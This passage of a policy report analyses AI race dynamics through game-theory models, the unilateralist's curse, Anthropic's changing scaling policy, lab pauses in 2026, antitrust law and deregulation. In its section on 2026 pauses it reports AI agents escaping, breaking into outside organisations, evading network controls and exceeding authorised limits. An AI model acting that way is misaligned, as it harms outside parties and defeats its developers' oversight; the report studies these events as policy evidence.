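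The title of the RAND report is therefore stronger than its result, which is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize for being first is large enough compared with the danger. Much of the dispute over which game AGI resembles is about c. Katzke and Futerman think the danger is extreme, which makes the race an assurance problem. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that defecting is always the better choice and that AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. The paper is preliminary and was written with AI assistance, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that defecting is better, which the other side disputes.

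In both rows of the table, a country should accelerate if its rival does, because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and it is a large one. With the invented numbers, if a second accelerating country added more than 2 to the cost, following would no longer be worthwhile, and a country might hold back even when its rival didn't.

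*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* considers two countries, one of which may be ahead, and finds four possible situations. If both countries think losing control would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they think it less bad and are nearly level, both race. Between these is the assurance problem, in which each country would pause if it trusted the other to pause. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Fear of being beaten then has little effect on the leader, and the pressure to race comes from the country behind.

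Time also matters. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn interim returns from ordinary AI while they wait. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, and F its return from accelerating alone. If each country fixes its strategy in advance, mutual restraint is stable when

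((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With the numbers above and c at 1, a 10% chance of AGI per round means that restraint must yield at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone, and a 50% chance means it must yield at least 1 more. So a country that thinks AGI is near has less reason to wait, even if nothing else changes. It is also unclear why restraint would yield more in the meantime. The countries can do better if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other accelerates, but that works only if each can detect what the other is doing.

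### Adding fear to the formula

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same c. Suppose instead that c is really 3 and each country estimates it with a typical error of 1. If a country accelerates when it thinks c is below 2, each has a 16% chance of wrongly seeing a prisoner's dilemma, and there is a 29% chance that at least one does. This is the unilateralist's curse with two parties and V* = −1. When only one country makes the mistake, it accelerates, and the other, if it notices, does better to follow even though it judged the danger correctly.

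The next example, which is this report's own arithmetic, keeps the five parties from the basic formula, with V* at −1 and independent errors of typical size 1. Suppose each party also thinks being beaten would be a loss of 1, as large as the true harm. If a party puts the probability that at least one rival will act at q, it acts whenever its estimate is above −q.

At first, each party expects the others to follow their honest estimates. A party that does so holds back with probability F(1) = 0.841, so the chance that at least one of four rivals acts is 1 − 0.841^4, or about 0.50. Each party therefore acts if its estimate is above −0.50, which requires an error above 0.50. It now holds back with probability F(0.50) = 0.692, and the chance that at least one of the five acts is 1 − 0.692^5, or about 0.84.

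But each party can work out that the others are afraid too. The chance that at least one of the four rivals acts is then 1 − 0.692^4, or 0.77. The bar drops to −0.77, each party holds back with probability F(0.23) = 0.591, and the chance that someone acts is 1 − 0.591^5, or 93%. Repeating the calculation changes the result less each time, until the parties' expectations of one another match their behavior.

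| What each party expects of its rivals | Chance it gives to a rival acting | Its bar for acting | Chance that it acts | Chance that at least one of five acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores them | not considered | 0 | 16% | 58% |
| They follow honest estimates | 50% | −0.50 | 31% | 84% |
| They fear rivals who follow honest estimates | 77% | −0.77 | 41% | 93% |
| They fear others as much as it does | 92% | −0.92 | 47% | 96% |

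In the last row, about two-thirds of the parties that act have an estimate below zero. They think the initiative does more harm than good but go ahead because they expect somebody else to. Rotblat may have been in this position.

The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. If the loss from being beaten were half as large, the chance that someone acts would settle near 77%, and if it were twice as large, someone would almost certainly act. With two parties instead of five, fear raises the chance only from 29% to 39%. Fear also has little effect when the harm is plain. If V* is −2 and the loss from being beaten is still 1, the chance with five parties rises from 11% to 14%. Fear does the most damage when many parties can act and the harm is large enough to matter but small enough for honest people to miss.

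The illustration also assumes that each party misjudges V* but correctly judges how often its rivals act, and that it learns nothing about V* from their restraint. It counts the harm from a party's own act in full even if a rival also acts, which fits cases where every extra project adds danger. If the harm happens only once, no matter who causes it, a party that expects a rival to act has less to lose by acting, and the bar falls to −q/(1 − q). The chance that someone acts is then 97% after one step and almost 100% after two.

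Fear lowers everyone's bar for acting, including that of the parties who judged the initiative correctly. Under the plain curse, the most optimistic party does the harm itself. When the others are afraid of being beaten, it also gives them a reason to act. Suppose one of the five is certain to go ahead and the other four know it. Their bar drops to −1, each acts half the time, and the chance that at least one of the four joins in rises from 50% to 94%, so one reckless project is likely to become several.

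*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the related argument that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. A country that races because it fears a rival may therefore create that rival. Whether China is racing is disputed, but in the illustration a mistaken fear lowers the bar as much as a correct one.

### If developers want profit or power

One objection is that none of this describes AI developers, because they want money, prestige or power. Bostrom and colleagues state that self-interest does not cause the curse, so if self-interest explains what developers do, the curse may not be needed to explain it.

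The objection is right that the percentages assume everyone serves the common good. But private gain can be treated as another reason for a lower bar. If it is worth 0.5 in the units of the illustration, each of the five parties acts when its estimate of the common good is above −0.5, and the chance that someone acts is 84%, the same as after the first step of fear. Someone watching a single decision could not tell whether profit or fear drove it. If the rivals stop, however, the fear goes away but the profit motive remains. When both are present, the chance that someone acts is above 99%.

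Even if developers are selfish, having more of them still makes it more likely that one will go ahead, since one willing party is enough. A selfish developer can also be too optimistic about what it will gain, as a bidder who overpays is. The objection doesn't apply to the race model or the RAND model, because neither assumes that anyone cares about the common good.

Better information and good manners offer much less hope of solving the problem when a developer isn't acting for the common good. The principle of conformity begins "When acting out of concern for the common good", so a developer without that concern has no reason to follow it. Evidence that a model could hurt other people will not stop a developer that ignores harm to others, though evidence that it could destroy the developer might.

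Self-interest can also produce restraint. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, yet they still hold back when the risk is high enough. When the risk is low, they race. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, which is again an assurance problem. The two firms do better by holding back than by racing if the risk of disaster is at least as large as the growth in profits they would jointly give up by slowing down. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

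That result is encouraging, but it depends on the firms judging the risk correctly. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms have the same view of it. Real firms would have to estimate the risk, and the firm with the lower estimate might conclude that only racing makes sense while the other concludes that both should hold back. Their honest disagreement would then determine the outcome, even though neither firm cared about anyone else.

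## Why companies find it hard to hold back alone

The curse is stronger when more AI companies can take the same dangerous step. Nobody publishes a reliable count of these companies, and the number depends on the step. Only a handful can train the best model in the world at any moment, but more can train one as good as last year's best.

### How many developers can act

Six American companies have signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nvidia mostly sells chips, which leaves about five that compete to train the most capable models. A wider count comes from *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in 2023, and 11 other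 companies have since adopted similar ones. Twelve is only a rough count of frontier developers, because a company can have a framework without being able to train a frontier model, or the reverse.

Chinese developers of open-weight models are some way behind the leaders but close to one another. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index. According to SiliconANGLE, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and put two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, at 45 and 44. Adding these three developers to the five American ones makes eight parties. With V* at −1, the chance that at least one party acts is 58% for five parties, 75% for eight and 87% for twelve.

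A company considering a pause needs to know the gap in months, and a gap of 12 points can't be converted directly. Axios reported that open-weight models were closing the gap but gave no figures. Cybersecurity offers a rough measure of how fast a dangerous ability spreads among the leading companies. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. By November OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. The two models faced different tests, but OpenAI was probably less than seven months behind, since it may have had the ability well before it announced the model.

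The number of capable developers grows because researchers publish methods and change jobs, chips get cheaper, and AI now does some of the research. If the number of developers able to reproduce a given model started at five and doubled every year, the chance of a harmful act would rise from 58% to 82% after one year and 97% after two, even if nobody became less careful. The doubling is only an assumption, but the upward trend is hard to dispute.

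### Why one open release settles the matter

Nobody can recall published weights or make the people who download them keep the safeguards. A developer that sells access can screen requests and answers, but anyone running their own copy can leave the screening out and retrain the model to stop refusing. Anthropic (2023) set tests that a dangerous model would have to pass before release, and acknowledged that a model with public weights might be unable to pass them.

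An open release also changes the choice that other developers face. Suppose four developers each withhold a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a fifth publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The four are no longer protecting anyone from that danger, but they are still losing customers. Each can now release its own model and correctly say that doing so adds little to the risk.

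Publishing a model makes other companies' restraint ineffective only up to that model's level of capability. If the best open model is well behind the best closed one, the leading companies' caution about their newest models still has some effect. Large models also need expensive hardware to run, which stops some people from using them for a while.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and what replaced it

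Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a public attempt by one developer to bind itself whatever its rivals did. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each requiring stronger protections than the one below. The levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to provide these protections. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's proposals, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" these protocols.

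The pledge depended very little on what rivals did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own to do the same, and said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

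The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a wider exception. It still contained the promise to pause training if security fell short, but under another footnote Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

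In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0, citing a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones would be less able to study safety or make AI useful to the public. It accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

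Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate much of AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish its findings with outside review. The company expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee that its models will be safe at that level.

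An appendix sets out the circumstances in which Anthropic still promises to delay. The last row of this table, which is not in the appendix, covers the case that the other rows leave open.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead, and no rival will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
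| Every rival with a comparable model can show that its risks are contained | To match or exceed the rivals' safety, and to delay until it does |
| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

A party in an assurance problem would behave in nearly this way, holding back if it is confident that the others will. But the policy makes no promise in the case its own argument describes, and leaving that case requires evidence that is hard to get. Suppose Anthropic had four relevant rivals, all of them safe, and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence that each one was. It would get that evidence for all four only 41% of the time. One secretive rival would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise, much as one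 refusal can block a treaty.

The promise that applies when Anthropic leads ends if it loses the lead. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the best team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead.

These commitments also start late, because they apply only to a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which suggests that this threshold may be near, although METR used a different baseline.

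Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* wondered whether the company would still pause in situations the policy didn't list. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to, and by July it had added, in version 3.4, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in those situations. That leaves the decision to its managers' judgment at the time, which the 2023 pledge was meant to avoid.

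### Whether the reasons hold up

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the rewrite besides competition. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Politics had also turned against regulation, and the strictest security seemed out of reach for any company acting alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes its own highest security level as "currently not possible".

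A developer with no rivals could deal with all of this by waiting. It could finish the trial before training the next model, and wait years for better security if necessary. A developer with rivals could fall behind if it waits, so competition is the main reason companies find it hard to hold back alone.

One more careless developer adds little risk, so each can justify going ahead, but the group is worse off when they all do. In the basic formula with V* at −1, four parties have a 50% chance of causing the harm and five have a 58% chance. Each of the five adds only eight percentage points to the risk from the other four, yet together they create the whole 58% risk. Anthropic seems aware of the temptation to reason this way. Under version 3.0, if this reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in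 its governance, must both approve the risk report, which must explain how the comparison with rivals affected the decision.

There is also evidence that acting alone can work. Anthropic introduced its third-level protections in May 2025, including programs that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, but the pattern makes sense. A company can lead by example when a safeguard is cheap both for it and for the rivals who copy it, but a long pause in training would be expensive.

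### Similar clauses in other frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, left themselves room to do less if a rival was careless. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

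The clauses have different triggers. OpenAI's required an actual release. Anthropic's 2025 footnote required only that a rival be about to pass a threshold, so a forecast could trigger it, and forecasts about rivals are easy to get wrong. Google DeepMind's wording did not depend on any single event. OpenAI's conditions were the strictest, although OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

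Each clause is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that one developer's low standards can lower everyone's. The most optimistic developer's release also allows the others to relax their standards without breaking any promise.

### The companies that stopped in 2026

Several companies still held back during 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August on models meant for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on August 31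 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On September 20 another OpenAI agent got around network controls during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

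None of these pauses seems to have lasted long. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI arranged for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run, so it evidently had a large run by then. Hong's tests of AI on real work, from the same year, included a model called GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The letter and the essay

The OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wanted something longer and more general. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as he thought it had in the Manhattan Project. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. OpenAI's involvement makes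 the petition weaker evidence of an employee revolt, but better evidence that managers shared the employees' view, or at least found it useful.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. His plan had three steps:

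1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access to their systems, at the level an employee has, so that the evaluators can check safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training.
2. American developers coordinate the pace of their work.
3. Governments cooperate on the pace worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. That step reduces a company's privacy somewhat but hardly slows it down. The other two steps would slow development and need other parties' consent, so on its own, Anthropic promised only what it could do without falling behind. This is consistent with version 3.0 of its policy.

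Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, replied that Amodei was right. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

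Zuckerberg claimed in his reply that companies can already hold back alone when they have reason to, and the summer's events partly support him. But if each developer decides for itself when it has reason to, the most optimistic one still determines how fast development goes.

### What had come of the promises by December

The promise on evaluators led OpenAI to sign agreements with four outside groups on November 16 (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), though this was less than Altman had led people to expect. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless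 OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

In September Altman had spoken of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

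No official standard existed, but a proposal had been public for two months. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for openness about the terms of their access. OpenAI's scheme does well in using several groups with different expertise, and Apollo has published its terms. The scheme does less well on editorial control, because OpenAI decides what counts as confidential, at least initially. Thezvi's judgment that the scheme is welcome but falls short of Altman's pledge seems fair.

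Anthropic's record is also mixed. METR's review reached conclusions that were uncomfortable for the company, but METR had access for eleven weeks rather than permanently, and Anthropic made heavy redactions.

The companies had barely begun taking steps that would slow any of them down. Under the accord, they aim to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, Reuters reported. Neither milestone limits the speed of development. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, but those talks had started before Amodei's essay. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

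### What the pauses show

Companies can sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work more than once in 2026, and Anthropic stopped some of its own, without waiting for a treaty or a law.

The companies risked little by pausing, though, compared with what the letter and the essay asked for. Two weeks is a small part of a lead that could be as long as seven months. Amodei's year or two is longer than such a lead, so a company that paused alone for that long would probably lose it. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused within weeks of each other, so neither can have lost much ground to the other.

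Every pause also followed an incident. An agent that breaks into other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulators, and in November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A company in that position has selfish reasons to stop, whatever its rivals do. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would stop for a danger that had not yet caused an incident, or one that would mainly harm other people. A disaster that happens only once may have no earlier incident to prompt a pause.

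Delaying a model's release protects the public from misuse but does little to slow the race, because the company can keep using the model to build the next one. Anthropic kept Mythos unreleased in April, and by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

Restraint by some companies still reduces the risk. If two of five developers stop and the rest don't speed up in response, the chance that any developer takes a harmful step with V* at −1 falls from 58% to 40%. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the companies most willing to stop are likely those that judged the step most harmful, and they were the least likely to take it anyway. John Strand, who owns a security firm and had been inclined to think that the companies' calls to slow down were for show, told TechRadar that their sincerity almost didn't matter, because a slowdown works only if each party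 believes the others will slow down too.

### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Some people suspect that the leaders want a slowdown because it would protect their position. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, "reads as a positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the familiar charge that he must be protecting his market share or frightening the public to slow competitors. She thinks he is close to the frontier and feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Neither Quartz nor Ojha can see his motives, and he could be sincere and still profit from being believed.

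Different rules would benefit different companies. If only the most advanced developers had to stop, their competitors could catch up. If everyone had to stop where they were, the leaders would keep their lead without having to compete for it. Compulsory testing falls somewhere between, since it favors large companies, which can spread the cost of a test over more customers.

In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block models that failed. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's policy separately recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Such a law would have little effect on a new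 company training modest models.

Amodei wants governments to be able to block or reverse a release. This would affect developers that publish weights most. Nobody can recall published weights, so a cautious government would have to block their release in advance. That would remove some of the cheapest competition faced by companies that sell access, including Anthropic. The benefit to Anthropic doesn't prove that the argument is a pretext, because the same rule follows from the fact that weights can't be recalled.

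The suspicion is therefore a good reason to read the details of any proposal closely and to prefer tests and thresholds that the leaders don't write. It isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is, because a company can profit from warning about a real risk as well as an exaggerated one.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

The five or so leading companies could try to agree on a slower pace, since a joint decision goes wrong far less often than five separate ones, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. European Union law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, though it exempts some whose benefits consumers share.

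Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay training for six months would be open to the same objection, although a court might treat a risk of catastrophe differently. No court seems to have ruled on such a case.

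Competition law has good reasons to restrict agreements between rival companies. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. If AI companies were free to agree on how much caution to take, they could also agree to take less.

Each company can still lawfully pause alone, and can publish the conditions under which it would, as Anthropic has. Discussing the timing of a pause with rivals is legally risky, but companies can ask the government together for a law that binds them all, because American courts protect joint lobbying even when the law they seek would restrict competition. That may be one reason the employees addressed their letter to Washington.

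Encouragement from officials doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees knew of their scheme and tacitly approved it. So the White House accord would probably not protect companies that added a private agreement on the pace of development, and private parties could sue them for triple damages. Congress could pass a law exempting such agreements.

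Hassabis's proposal looks designed for this problem. He suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. An AI version without a law behind it would have less protection from antitrust claims. It would still be easier to defend in court if it tested models against published safety criteria than if it set release dates, even if both approaches delayed the same models.

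## How governments weaken, delay or block rules

A law can hold back all rival companies at once, which they can't safely do by private agreement. If every developer needed its government's approval before releasing a dangerous model, the most optimistic company could no longer decide alone. But governments would then have the same problem, because each can allow what the others forbid. The government most favourable to an initiative would decide whether it happens somewhere.

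Moving the decision up to governments can still help a lot. If the eight developers counted earlier, five American and three Chinese, each decide alone on a harmful release with V* at −1, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 75%. If each also needs its own government's approval, and the two governments judge as accurately as the companies and independently of them, the chance falls to 15%. If developers could seek approval from any of twenty countries, at least one country would almost certainly give it, and the chance would rise back to 73%.

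National law protects people best while only a few countries can host a frontier developer. The 15% estimate is too optimistic, because regulators get much of their information from the companies and would share some of the companies' mistakes. Governments also fear falling behind other countries, which lowers their standards for approval.

No American law yet requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. In 2025 and 2026 federal policymakers were still arguing about whether developers should face binding rules, and officials who opposed such rules often cited the race with other countries.

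### The race as a reason

Three senior officials wrote in the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the White House, that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. The plan's main text, kept in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and tells agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI funding. States can still pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

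Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their safety tests to the federal government. The order was the closest thing to a binding federal rule on frontier models, and Congress has not replaced it.

The plan also encourages open weights. The White House left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer", but argued that American open models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic value". The race therefore gave the government a reason to want more open releases, which cannot be withdrawn once published. However, the same plan also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of the national security risks of frontier models.

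In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The proposal tied states' broadband money to compliance, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, and campaigners for states' rights and children's safety objected that it would harm consumers. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

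Trump then tried without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register, he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order set several things in motion:

- The attorney general was to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
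- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones.
- Two advisers were to draft a law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with the president's policy. The draft had to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI, but the list of exemptions did not mention catastrophic risk.

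An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has repeatedly argued that the administration lacks the power to do so. But the administration can still put pressure on states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier AI and considered it "unfixable". A Republican wrote the bill, which cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue them for retaliation.

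Trump had complained in the order that a patchwork of state rules was especially hard on start-ups. That concern can't explain the opposition to Utah's bill, whose heaviest duties fell on developers earning at least $500 million a year. The letter may not have killed the bill by itself, but the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, seems to have suffered no political harm. In June he unseated a senator from his own party with 69.5% of the vote.

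Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's law did not concern frontier models, so its replacement is only indirect evidence about rules on AGI.

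By September 2026 the companies were asking for limits, and the White House answered with the voluntary accord. The six signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court as a contract. A signatory that broke its public promises might still face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission. On the day of the signing Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Each company remains as free as before to train or release whatever it likes, so the most optimistic one still decides whether a system is built or released.

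### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest general duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. The European Commission, which had proposed the delay, said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut red tape and make European firms more competitive.

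The delay matters less for AGI because it applies to rules on ordinary uses of AI. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the EU left them in place. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create and report serious incidents. However, few of these developers are based in Europe.

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive bill with a single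 regulator.

### Is deregulation mutual?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks it depends on three assumptions:

1. Going faster gives a country a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow developers down a lot.
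3. Being ahead makes a country safer, even if its AI is less safe.

He argues that all three are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, he writes, so a country that drops its rules permanently gives up safety for a temporary lead. If its rivals do the same, they all face more danger and none gains a lead.

The first two assumptions are harder to dismiss than Abiri allows. In September 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model scored about 20% below the leading American model on the Artificial Analysis index. That is a different measure and leaves out closed Chinese models, but the gap has evidently not vanished. Abiri cites companies that found good governance made their work easier, and Anthropic judged the cost of its third-level protections reasonable. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group,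 estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions, and most of the money comes from ordinary uses of AI, so it can't show what a safety rule for a few frontier developers would cost.

A simpler test is whether governments behaved as the title suggests, each relaxing its rules because of the others.

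| Case | Reason its supporters gave | Effect on rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | The race with China | None, because the Senate removed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | The race with "adversaries", and the cost of 50 sets of rules | Pressure on states, including Utah |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies can police themselves without stifling AI | Promises instead of a law |
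| EU delay, 2026 | Unfinished standards and competitiveness | None on general-purpose models |
| Britain's missing bill | Staying in step with Washington and attracting companies, according to press reports | No binding rules |

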